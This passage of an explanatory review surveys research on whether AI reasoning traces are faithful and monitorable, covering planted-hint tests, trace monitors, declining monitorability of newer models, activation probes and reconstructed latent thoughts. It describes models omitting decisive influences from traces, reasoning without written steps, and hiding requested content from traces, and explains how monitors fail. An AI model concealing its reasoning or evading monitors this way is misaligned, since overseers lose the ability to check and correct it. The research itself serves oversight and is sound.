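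Unfaithful cases are much easier to construct than faithful ones. If a planted hint certainly decided the answer and the trace never mentions it, the trace leaves out something important. To establish that a trace is faithful, a researcher would have to show that it leaves out nothing important, and not planting a hint isn't enough to show that.

A test needs both faithful and unfaithful traces. A method that flags 90 out of 100 traces known to be unfaithful, but also flags 60 out of 100 faithful ones, is right only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A method could also detect omitted hints well but miss other problems, such as a trace that describes steps the model never took, which is the mistake Claude 3.5 Haiku made when it explained its addition.

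### Incomplete traces can still be informative

Faithfulness is a relation between a model's trace and its computation, while monitorability also depends on the observer. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

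One way to measure what a trace contributes is to give it to a monitor, often another language model, and see how much the monitor improves. If the monitor catches 60 of 100 cases of misbehaviour from the actions alone and 85 when it can also read the trace, the trace helps it catch 25 more, even if the trace leaves a lot out. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

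The main argument that traces should be informative is that models need them for hard problems. Korbak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a reasoning model's trace can be part of its computation. Similarly, someone multiplying two long numbers on paper has to write down the intermediate results. She may leave out why she chose that method, or that a friend told her the answer would be even, but an observer can still follow most of the work and spot mistakes.

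Planted hints test the opposite situation, because a model can copy the hinted answer without working anything out or needing to write the hint down. Anthropic acknowledges that its questions were not difficult enough to require a trace, and that models might be unable to avoid revealing their reasoning on harder tasks. The 25% and 39% figures are good evidence that traces can omit a decisive influence, but they don't reliably estimate how much a trace omits when the model has to work through a long problem.

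There is also some evidence against this optimistic view. Anthropic found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. But a hard question doesn't always require the model to write anything down, particularly if the hint supplies the answer, so this finding is weak evidence about tasks where the model has to write.

People disagree about whether monitoring requires faithful traces. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists faithfulness as one of five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work. The other four are that the model needs its trace for complex reasoning, people can read the trace, the monitor catches harmful behaviour, and the trace adds information beyond what the model's actions reveal.

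Complete faithfulness seems too strong a requirement for monitoring. In some traces from Anthropic's reward experiment, the model argued for the factually correct option and then switched abruptly to the hinted one without justification. Such a trace misrepresents why the model chose its answer, but an alert monitor could notice the switch and investigate. Conversely, a trace could describe the computation accurately but in terms too technical for the monitor to judge.

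Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, therefore argue that researchers should not use evidence of one as evidence of the other. They distinguish four claims that people often run together:

- someone outside the company can see the trace;
- the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer;
- a monitor can detect the behaviour in question better than a simple baseline can;
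- researchers can locate a compact mechanism inside the model that causes the behaviour.

In their first case study, models looked for security flaws in computer code. A jury of three language models saw the code, the trace, the model's answer and the correct answer, and judged whether the model's analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. For one tested model, the jury got 42% of cases right, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. Across three tested models, it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Two human experts agreed moderately well on one model's analyses (κ = 0.56), so people could make these judgments with some consistency.

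In the second study, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after the model received a hint from an authority, but a rule based only on the final answer did just as well. Seven attempts to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change failed.

The general argument is stronger than either case. In the first study, the evidence that the traces were faithful is borderline. An intervention on the model's activations changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while random interventions changed between 5 and 11 (p = .051), so the study is not a clear example of a monitor failing to understand a faithful trace. In the second, the monitor didn't need the trace, so its success is little evidence of how informative the trace was. Still, the two properties have different definitions, and a claim about either one needs a test of that property.

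In practice, less faithful traces tend to be harder to monitor. Gema and colleagues had two language models monitor traces. Both monitors did worse in conditions where the models that wrote them more often followed a preference without recording that decision, with correlations of −.54 and −.78. A researcher could reasonably treat a low faithfulness score as a warning that monitoring may be unreliable, as long as she then tests the monitor.

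### Newer models write down less of what they do

A trace is also weaker evidence if the model can change the trace's contents on request. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, calls this ability controllability. The researchers paired questions from standard tests with instructions about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters, and measured how often the models followed them. Across more than 13,000 tasks and 13 models, compliance rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models often wrote in the trace that they were not following the instruction, and still did not follow it afterwards.

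Larger models had somewhat more control, and models had less when they reasoned for longer. In one small model, control fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but said it didn't know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low.

Scores soon rose sharply. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, gives the model a score of 60.9% on traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. On traces of that length, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 1.7%. The March results covered traces of all lengths, so the best comparison is among these three models.

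Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's summary that Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The company also says that Astra can complete many more tasks without any trace. Google DeepMind has described its Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, although the company still finds the traces legible and informative.

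These are mostly companies' reports on their own models, but a government body has reached a similar conclusion. On 2 December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported, based on pre-release tests, that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

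One of AISI's measurements bears on the argument that models must write down their work on hard problems. The researchers estimated how long mathematics problems would take a strong competition student, then had models solve them without writing any steps. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. None of the earlier models tested had got beyond about six minutes.

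The argument still holds for problems above that level, and work that takes a person several days is presumably well above it. But far more problems now fall below it, including most of the puzzles and test questions that researchers have used to study dialogue in traces. Counting the perspectives in DeepSeek-R1's trace may therefore have captured much more of that model's reasoning than the same count would for Astra, even if the two traces looked alike.

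AISI also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at following instructions to omit particular content from a trace, though they still struggled to keep it out of traces tens of thousands of words long. This finding covers only models given explicit instructions, and the report has no figures on how often anything similar happens in ordinary use.

The reasons for the decline are not entirely clear. A November 2026 OpenAI study compared models from GPT-5 to Astra and, according to the Russian business outlet Инк, attributed the decline partly to greater ability and partly to design choices, training methods and efforts to save computing power. A smaller model with a long trace can sometimes match a larger one with a short trace and is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power. If saving computing power is part of the reason for the decline, developers could in principle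 choose to use more of it to get more informative traces.

In some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at getting past a monitor, so the researchers treat controllability as an indirect sign of risk. In some direct tests, monitoring the trace was less reliable for the later GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's system card for the later model, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

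## Reading a model's reasoning from its activations

If newer models write down less of their reasoning, researchers can look for the rest in the activations. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, computes 2,560 activations for each token at each of its 32 layers, or about 41 million for a 500-token reply. Researchers have to decide which patterns to look for in these numbers and then check that the patterns mean what they seem to mean.

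### What a probe can show

A probe is a small program that predicts some property from a model's activations. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes to predict a model's yes-or-no answer using only its activations from just before it began to reason.

1. They ran the model on 500 training questions and saved the activations at the last token of the prompt.
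2. They sorted these by the answer the model went on to give, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, w = μ(yes) − μ(no).
3. They scored 500 new questions by how closely the activations x pointed in that direction, s = cos(x, w).
4. They compared the scores with the model's answers. Their summary measure, the AUC, is the probability that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

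Random guessing is often too easy a baseline for a probe, because the wording of a question can reveal a lot about what the model will do. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that could act or abstain, and found that the text alone predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.631. A probe with an AUC of 0.65 would have predicted it only slightly better than the text did.

Even a probe that easily beats its baseline shows only that the information is present. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists three ways a successful probe can mislead. It may detect something that correlates with the property, the model's later layers may never use the information, or a complex enough probe may find patterns in noise.

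Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy demonstrated the second problem in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020). They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes could tell past from present tense in new sentences 78% to 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The probes did about as well on models trained with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word representations that the models started with. When the researchers began with random representations, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%.

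A model can also fail to use information that would have helped it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct answer on 73.9% of the trials in which the model answered incorrectly.

Researchers have to remove the information a probe detects to find out whether the model uses that information. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that detects whether a statement is true, in a model instructed to answer deceptively. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, then ranked the features by how much the probe relied on them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists.

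Across five runs, removing features on both lists changed 10.5% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed 5.9%, and removing random features changed 1.0%. In the main experiment, removing a larger set of features on both lists changed up to 27%. The probe had evidently picked up some information that affected the answer, along with much that mattered less. The autoencoder also missed about a fifth of the activations, measured by squared error, and the method cannot explain that part.

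### Eight roles in one trace

Herrmann and colleagues used the same kind of subtraction to track several roles through a trace. Their eight roles correspond to Schoenfeld's episodes: interpreter, analyst, planner, solver, explorer, verifier, monitor and arbiter, which commits to an answer. For each role, they gave the model instructions that encouraged it and others that discouraged it, then subtracted the average activations. The alignment of role k at token t is

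s(k, t) = (vₖ · aₜ) / ‖vₖ‖,

where vₖ is the direction for the role and aₜ stands for the activations. If there were only two numbers per token, a direction of (3, 4) and activations of (2, 1) would give (6 + 4)/5, or 2. Repeating the calculation at every token produces eight time series, which together make up the polylogue.

On average, the interpreter direction was strongest at the start of a response and the arbiter direction at the end, with explorer and solver in between. The text followed roughly the same order. But Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the only one of the four models without reasoning training, wrote almost nothing that a judge would label as exploring, even though its explorer direction stayed active. The model may have considered alternatives without writing them down, or the direction may respond to something other than exploring.

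The second explanation is quite plausible because the eight directions overlap so much. The researchers measured the overlap with the effective rank,

r = (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴,

where the σ's describe how far the set of directions extends along each independent axis. If all eight axes mattered equally, r would be 8, and if only one mattered, it would be 1. The highest value was 3.74. Some of the overlap may come from the method, since the researchers built every direction from the same prompt template.

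The researchers measured how well the activations matched the labels on the text. For each paragraph, they ranked the roles by activation and gave a score of 1 if the paragraph's label ranked first, 1/2 if it ranked second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Random rankings score 0.34 on average. The frequency baseline in the table ranks the roles by how common they are in the text.

| Model | Effective rank | Match, frequency baseline | Match, activations | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, steered |
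|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 3.74 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 63.3% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 2.83 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 62.3% | 64.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 2.68 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 53.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 1.85 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 44.4% | 48.8% |

The activations beat the frequency baseline in two models, but in one of them the margin was only 0.01. Paragraphs that mix several roles would lower the match, but these results are still weak support for the labels on the directions.

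The polylogue helped predict whether the model's final answer was correct, but it did not clearly beat eight random directions used in the same calculation, so we can learn little about planners or verifiers from its success. In the DeepSeek model, the strongest predictor was the monitor direction at the last token, which was associated with wrong answers. The researchers take this to mean that the model was still monitoring its reasoning when it should have finished. A simpler explanation is that they limited responses to 3,072 tokens, so a model that reached the limit would stop partway through its work, often without an answer.

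For the steering test, the researchers took the five most predictive combinations of role and paragraph for each model and pushed the activations accordingly. Three models improved, by about 4, 11 and 22 correct answers out of 504 questions. The two smaller gains could easily be due to chance. Phi-4-reasoning lost about 73 correct answers, which is far too many to be chance. The researchers had chosen the layer and strength of the push using an earlier set of roles, only one of which was among the final eight, so a poor setting may have caused the drop. They also did not report steering with random directions, so it isn't clear that the roles had anything to do with the gains.

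### An answer before the reasoning

Probes can sometimes predict a model's answer before the model has written any reasoning. In the five small models that Cox and colleagues tested, the probes' AUC was at least 0.988 for spotting anachronisms, but only 0.688 to 0.878 for logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning improved accuracy most. When the researchers pushed the activations along the probe's direction, the models often changed their answers and wrote reasoning to support the new ones. In one case, the model justified its new answer by calling Lionel Messi a basketball player.

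This is good evidence that the direction affects the answer. It is weaker evidence that the model had decided in advance, because the researchers pushed at every token of the trace, not just before it began. Pushing in random directions also changed answers, up to about half the time when the push was strong, though the probe's direction consistently had more effect. In a reasoning model, neither kind of push changed many answers.

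Other decisions also vary in how early activations can predict them. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict from early activations whether a reasoning model would call an outside tool. Steering changed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test. In *Why2Speak*, by contrast, activations predicted the decision to act or abstain barely better than the text alone until three-quarters of the way through the trace. The AUC rose to 0.976 only at the end.

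In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked answers through the traces of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared a probe with cutting the trace short to make the model answer immediately, and with having a second language model read the trace so far and identify any answer already reached. Simple probes that used one token's activations did little better than chance, so they used a probe that learns which earlier tokens to weight most.

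On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall, the probe could predict the answer well before a reader of the trace could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both started near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose over a trace was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's text lagged behind its activations even on many hard questions.

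In one trace about the phrase "New World Order", the probe's confidence was over 90% from the start, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through the four options three times. In another trace, about Python, the probe's top answer changed around when the model wrote that Python 3 differs from Python 2. A coder who counts viewpoints could easily score both traces as debates, but only the second shows any sign that the debate changed the answer.

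The researchers also counted passages in which DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation. These made up 2.0% of steps in traces where the probe was confident throughout and 4.5% in the others. Such passages therefore tend to accompany uncertainty in the activations, although the difference is smaller than the abstract's "almost exclusively" suggests. The probe's prediction sometimes shifted before the written reconsideration and sometimes after it, depending on the model, the questions and the size of the window the researchers used.

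### Second thoughts after the answer has settled

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces after every sentence and made the model answer each time. Usually one sentence, which they call the commitment boundary, raised the model's confidence far more than any other. In traces by gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the trace in gemma-4-26B-A4B-it and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b.

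The models often went on to question and recheck the answer, but this rarely changed it. Scalena and colleagues call such reasoning epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. They also tested this by altering 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's working on competition mathematics problems. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they altered numbers up to the boundary and removed everything after it, and in 95% when they altered only numbers after the boundary.

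The second condition was easier, though, because the model could still use the intact working. The result also follows partly from how the boundary is defined. Researchers locate it by working backwards from the final answer, so a late objection that overturned an answer would normally fall before the boundary. The tails therefore consist mostly of checks that found nothing to change. Such checks can still be useful, because they might have caught an error.

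The researchers also left out traces in which the model could answer correctly without any reasoning, and measured only the answers they forced the model to give. They accept that the later text could have other uses, such as calibrating the model's confidence.

The evidence of rival answers is better before the boundary. When forced to answer early, gpt-oss-20b often gave a different answer from its final one, with an average probability of 0.69. Separate attempts at the same mathematics problem tended to pass through the same interim answers (median Jaccard index 0.71). Traces with such interim answers were more than twice as long as the rest. The model seems to have favoured one answer and then another, which is closer to changing one's mind than to holding two views at once.

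### A name about to appear

A probe that seems to read a model's decision partway through a reasoning trace can instead be picking up the next word the model will write. A model that weighs several candidate answers writes their names, and its activations just before each name must contain the information needed to write that name. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two signals by training one probe to predict the next candidate the text would mention and another to predict the final answer.

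They tested both probes at the same point in each of 353 correct pieces of reasoning by Qwen3.5-4B, just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate and before it had named the right one. The first probe identified the next name 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing among the wrong candidates. The second identified the final answer only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. The second probe's accuracy was also near chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, but rose to 85.7% one token before.

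Anyone looking for an internal dialogue in a model's activations can be seriously misled. If the activations favour one candidate and then another, they may look like two viewpoints alternating when the model is only about to write two names.

The problem does not undermine every early readout. Han and colleagues also tested a different model, Qwen3-8B, with a probe that used the whole trace so far, and found that the final answer to MMLU questions was much easier to predict than the next mention. They could not identify the reason for the difference because the task, model and probe all changed at once. The result agrees with what Boppana and colleagues found on similar questions. A name about to appear could also hardly explain a confident prediction at the start of a long trace.

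### Tracing one answer step by step

An attribution graph tries to show how a model gets from its input to its output, instead of testing for one property at a time. *Circuit Tracing*, which introduced the method Anthropic used for its 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, substitutes a more interpretable component for parts of the model that transform information at a single token. Researchers then go through these steps:

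1. They run one prompt and record which features of the substitute are active.
2. They calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the next token.
3. They remove weak contributions and group features with similar meanings.
4. They change some of the features in the original model to test whether the graph predicts what happens.

In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues found that the word "capital" activated features that push the model to name a capital city. Together with the "Texas" features, these raised the probability of "Austin". The graph also contained a weaker shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model combined a two-step inference with a direct association in the same run.

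The method takes as given how the model moves information between tokens, so it does not explain why the model drew on "Dallas". Most prompts did not yield a satisfying graph, and even a good graph leaves out small contributions and whatever the substitute fails to reproduce. Each graph also explains only one output token, so tracing a 500-token argument would take 500 graphs and some way to combine them.

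### Words the model is ready to use

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues looked for concepts that are available to a model even if it hasn't mentioned them. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how activations affect what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. It is named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens finds the concepts that a model is "poised to verbalize".

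The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space. Once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When they prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities. This effect on reasoning is stronger evidence than a probe alone could provide.

The J-space accounts for only a small part of what the model does. Its patterns are smaller than others in the activations, and fluent writing, grammar and simple recall mostly don't use it. It would still be a promising place to look for unspoken alternatives. But if both "ten" and "five" were active while Claude worked on the bat-and-ball problem, a list of active concepts would not show which answer Claude was defending or whether it was comparing the two.

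The title refers to a theory that people become conscious of information when it enters a "global workspace" that many brain processes share. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who work on that theory, explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that they discussed the findings with Anthropic while the report was still changing. Hugging Face's *J-Space* concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

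### Reasoning with nothing to read

A model can do some reasoning in a single pass, as with Dallas and Texas, but its number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can take before it has to produce a token. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) uses this limit to argue that a long chain of dependent steps has to take place in the trace. The model produces its final answer in one pass, so once the trace ends, it must be possible to compute the answer from the question and the trace in a few steps. The argument is mathematical and does not establish how hard a problem a particular large model can solve in a single pass.

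Extra tokens allow more computation even if they are meaningless. When a model processes a row of dots, it runs all its layers at each dot, and later tokens can use the results. In 2024, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman showed that models trained to use such dots could solve some artificial problems that they could not solve when they had to answer immediately. The dots let a model do more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence, because each dot starts again from the first layer with no written result to build on.

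Ordinary models may not use dots in this way. When Cox and colleagues replaced their models' reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. This suggests the models did not need the reasoning for those questions, but it does not show that the ellipsis helped.

Coconut, a more radical design that researchers at Meta described in 2024, removes the words altogether. The model feeds its final activations back in as the next input instead of first choosing a word. This allows a longer sequence of steps, and each step can carry far more information than a single token. A list of numbers could in principle represent several possible next steps at once, much as Fernyhough suggests that condensed inner speech holds several perspectives together. A coder would have no turns to count, and researchers would have to rely entirely on methods like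 those above.

### Asking a model about a planted thought

Researchers can also ask a model what is in its activations. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude models could answer such questions accurately. He found a direction for a concept, added it to the activations, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. On control trials he added nothing. The models sometimes identified the concept but more often failed.

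Asking a model to report a planted thought is a better test than asking about its ordinary reasoning, because experimenters know what they planted. The test needs both the hit rate (how often the model reports a planted thought) and the false-alarm rate (how often it reports one when there is none). Suppose a model says yes on 30 of 100 trials with a planted thought and 10 of 100 without. Its yes answers are right 30 times out of 40. If it had also said yes on 30 of the 100 trials without a planted thought, the same hit rate would not show that it could detect planted thoughts.

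A correct name is not enough evidence either, because steering a model towards "ocean" makes it more likely to write about oceans whether or not it has noticed anything. In the most convincing answers, the model reports an unusual thought before mentioning the concept, so it cannot have inferred the thought from its own text. This criterion resembles the observer test that Nisbett and Wilson proposed for people.

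Steering might also make a model answer yes to every question, so the experimenter should ask unrelated questions whose correct answer is no. A model that passes all these tests has still only detected an artificial disturbance. It might be much worse at reporting the smaller, overlapping patterns in its normal reasoning.

### What a full record would contain

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes a much more ambitious goal, thought logging, which means recording all of a system's most relevant propositional attitudes over time. A propositional attitude combines a proposition, such as "the ball costs ten cents", with an attitude to it, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or supposing it for the sake of argument.

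Most current methods find concepts, which are not enough to reveal a model's reasoning. Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even the full proposition would not show whether the system had it as a goal or was merely considering it. He allows for attitudes that differ from human beliefs and desires, and for simpler states such as a thermostat's target temperature, so researchers could log these states without first settling whether the system has a mind.

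For someone working on the bat-and-ball problem, an invented log might look like this.

| Moment | Proposition | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ball costs ten cents | Believes, with probability 0.8 |
| 2 | The ball costs ten cents | Supposes, in order to check |
| 3 | The total would then be $1.20 | Believes |
| 4 | The ball costs ten cents | Rejects |
| 5 | The ball costs five cents | Believes, with probability 0.95 |

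The table separates proposing an answer from testing and rejecting it, which a list of active numbers cannot do. It would also record a disagreement that the model never wrote down. A researcher would still have to intervene to find out whether the check at moment 2 caused the change at moment 4.

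## Inferring unrecorded thoughts from finished text

A researcher can save a model's activations, but most human writing survives only as a finished essay, proof or message. A mathematician may spend a week on an approach that fails, then publish a half-page proof that doesn't mention it.

AI researchers now have language models write the thoughts missing from finished text, mostly to get better training data. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that when people write, "there is often an internal dialogue that clarifies or even determines the written word". They call the missing material latent thoughts. If a model could recover what writers actually thought, researchers would have a record of internal dialogue for almost anything ever published.

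### Rewarding thoughts that predict the text

Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) developed an early method, *Quiet-STaR*, in which they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write short thoughts after every token of ordinary web text.

1. At each token, the model writes several candidate thoughts.
2. It predicts the next few tokens with and without each thought, and a small added network decides how to mix the two predictions.
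3. Training makes a thought more likely if it predicted the real text better than the other candidates did.

The model was not trained on the test questions, yet its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and from 36.3% to 47.2% on common-sense questions. The thoughts made little difference to the average token but helped more with hard ones, such as the name of a theorem.

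Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, compare each thought with having no thought at all:

r = log p(next token | text so far, thought) − log p̄(next token | text so far).

Here p̄ comes from a slightly out-of-date copy of the model that doesn't write a thought. If a thought raises the probability of the correct token from 0.2 to 0.4, its reward is log 2, about 0.69. This training raised a small model's average score across mathematics and science tests from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary training on the same text raised it only to 30.9%.

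In both methods, the model generates a thought before it is given the text that the thought should help predict, so a useful thought could be any kind of hint about that text.

### Working backwards from a passage

Ruan and colleagues let the model read the passage first, which is much closer to reconstruction. Their full algorithm has six steps.

1. A more capable model, GPT-4o-mini, writes thoughts for a first batch of mathematical web pages. Its instructions ask for missing background knowledge and the reasoning behind each claim.
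2. The researchers train a small model on this batch. In some examples the thought follows the passage, which teaches the model to infer thoughts from text. In others it comes first, which teaches the model to predict text from thoughts.
3. For each new passage, typically about eight sentences long, the small model writes four candidate thoughts.
4. A program gives each candidate a weight.
5. The program picks one candidate at random, with higher weights giving better odds.
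6. The researchers train the next version of the model on the passages and the chosen thoughts, then repeat the process from step 3.

The weight of a thought Z for a passage X is

w = p(Z) × p(X | Z) / q(Z | X),

where every term also depends on the text before the passage. The first term is how probable the thought was before the model saw the passage, and the second is how probable the thought makes the passage. The last term is how readily the model writes this thought after reading the passage. Dividing by it stops a thought from winning just because the model suggests it often.

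Suppose, with invented and unrealistically large numbers, that one thought had a probability of 0.02 beforehand, gives the passage a probability of 0.3, and is suggested by the model with a probability of 0.1. Its weight is 0.02 × 0.3 / 0.1 = 0.06. A second thought makes the passage more probable (0.5), but it was less probable beforehand (0.01) and the model suggests it more often (0.2), so its weight is only 0.025. The program would pick the first thought about 71% of the time.

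Over three rounds of this process, the small model improved on MATH, a set of competition problems. It also did better when the program had more candidates to choose from, up to eight, the most tested. On GSM8K, its scores fell with each round when it had only a few worked examples to follow, though they stayed above those of models trained on the original text alone. The scores no longer fell when the researchers trained the models specifically for that test.

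The gain from 5.7% to 25.4% on MATH that Ruan and colleagues highlight in their abstract comes from a separate experiment that used GPT-4o-mini's thoughts without weighting or selection.

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| More original pages, without repeats | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Rewritten pages that spell out the reasoning | 19.4% | 21.1% |
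| Original pages with matching thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |
| Thoughts mixed with unrelated passages | 22.4% | 20.2% |

### Useful thoughts and the author's thoughts

The last row of the table is a good reason not to treat the gains as evidence of what authors were thinking. In that row, the thoughts were separated from the passages they were meant to explain, but most of the improvement on MATH remained, so much of it must come from practice with worked reasoning of any kind. Matching the thoughts to the passages mattered far more on GSM8K, but a matching explanation can help even if it isn't the author's, just as a modern commentary can help a student follow Euclid without recovering what Euclid was thinking.

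Newer work suggests the same. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) has a language model insert thoughts into existing text wherever they seem to fit. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) inserts up to 32 thoughts per document. With 32, a model learned as much as it would have from 1.80 times as much original text. With 32 Wikipedia-style rewrites of each document instead, the multiple was 1.48, or 1.64 when the rewrites were joined to the original in one long document. Even the separate rewrites, which don't resemble the author's thinking, produced more than half of the gain that the inserted thoughts did.

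Even a perfect calculation often can't tell which thoughts an author had. Suppose someone solves the bat-and-ball problem and hands in "Five cents, because then the bat costs $1.05." She may have thought of ten cents first and corrected herself, or she may have gone straight to the right answer. In this invented example, the two routes were equally likely beforehand. The first would produce that exact text with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.8. After reading the text, the probability that she took the first route is

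(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53.

A method that always keeps the thought that best predicts the text would choose the first route and be wrong 47% of the time. It would also record a self-correction that may never have happened.

The answer also depends heavily on how common each route is. In the think-aloud study that Byrd and colleagues cite, 77% of correct responses on the mathematical test began with the correct answer. If the straight route therefore has a starting probability of 0.77 and the self-correction 0.23, the probability of the self-correction given the same text is only 0.25. Sampling by weight, as Ruan and colleagues do, takes starting probabilities into account, but those probabilities come from the model, and its estimates of how people usually think could easily be wrong.

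There are also usually many more than two possible routes. The program can choose only from the thoughts it generates, which may not include the true one. And a thought can predict the text well just by anticipating its wording. In one of Zelikman and colleagues' examples, a web page about proofs describes a step as the "trickiest for students", and the thought that helped predict this included the words "the more difficult", which is closer to a rough version of the phrase than to a reason for writing it.

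Selecting candidate thoughts by how well they predict the text has some value because it can rule out thoughts that would have led to a different text. For example, if a proof uses induction, a plan to argue by contradiction will usually score badly.

### Where the self-talk comes from

Reconstructed thoughts can sound very much like an internal dialogue. Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, look for the thinking behind existing texts, many of them stories. They have a language model draft a plan, then rewrite it one segment at a time, and keep whichever version gives the known text the lowest perplexity:

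PPL = exp[−(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | prompt, thought, earlier text)].

Here yₜ is token t of the known text and T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

The resulting thoughts contain lines such as "Wait, that's a bit too straightforward." But the researchers' prompts encouraged phrases like "Hmm" and "Wait" to make the reasoning seem more human and to prompt reflection. *OPERA* (2026) uses a similar method, and its prompt asks for frequent use of "wait" and "maybe". It also forbids the past tense, so that an account written after the answer reads as though it was written before.

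These may be sensible ways to make training data, and Wang and colleagues claim only to find thinking that could have produced the text. But a researcher who counted perspectives in these reconstructions would mostly be measuring the effect of the prompt. A model trained on them might well write the same phrases later, which is another reason to be careful about treating "wait" as a sign of a second viewpoint.

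People's reconstructions of a writer's thoughts can also be plausible but wrong. For *COIG-Writer* (2025), a collection of Chinese creative writing, annotators worked backwards from finished pieces to a prompt and a "hypothetical" series of decisions. The checks covered whether each step followed from the last and whether anything contradicted the finished piece, so an invented account of how someone wrote a story could pass all of them.

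### Checking guesses against people's own notes

To check whether inferred thoughts are right, researchers need thoughts that people recorded at the time. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people online. Each participant chose two everyday tasks and had ten minutes to do each one with a chatbot. Under each message they sent, they could click a button and note why they sent it. Under each reply, they could note their reaction. The chatbot, which ran on one of 20 language models, did not receive the notes.

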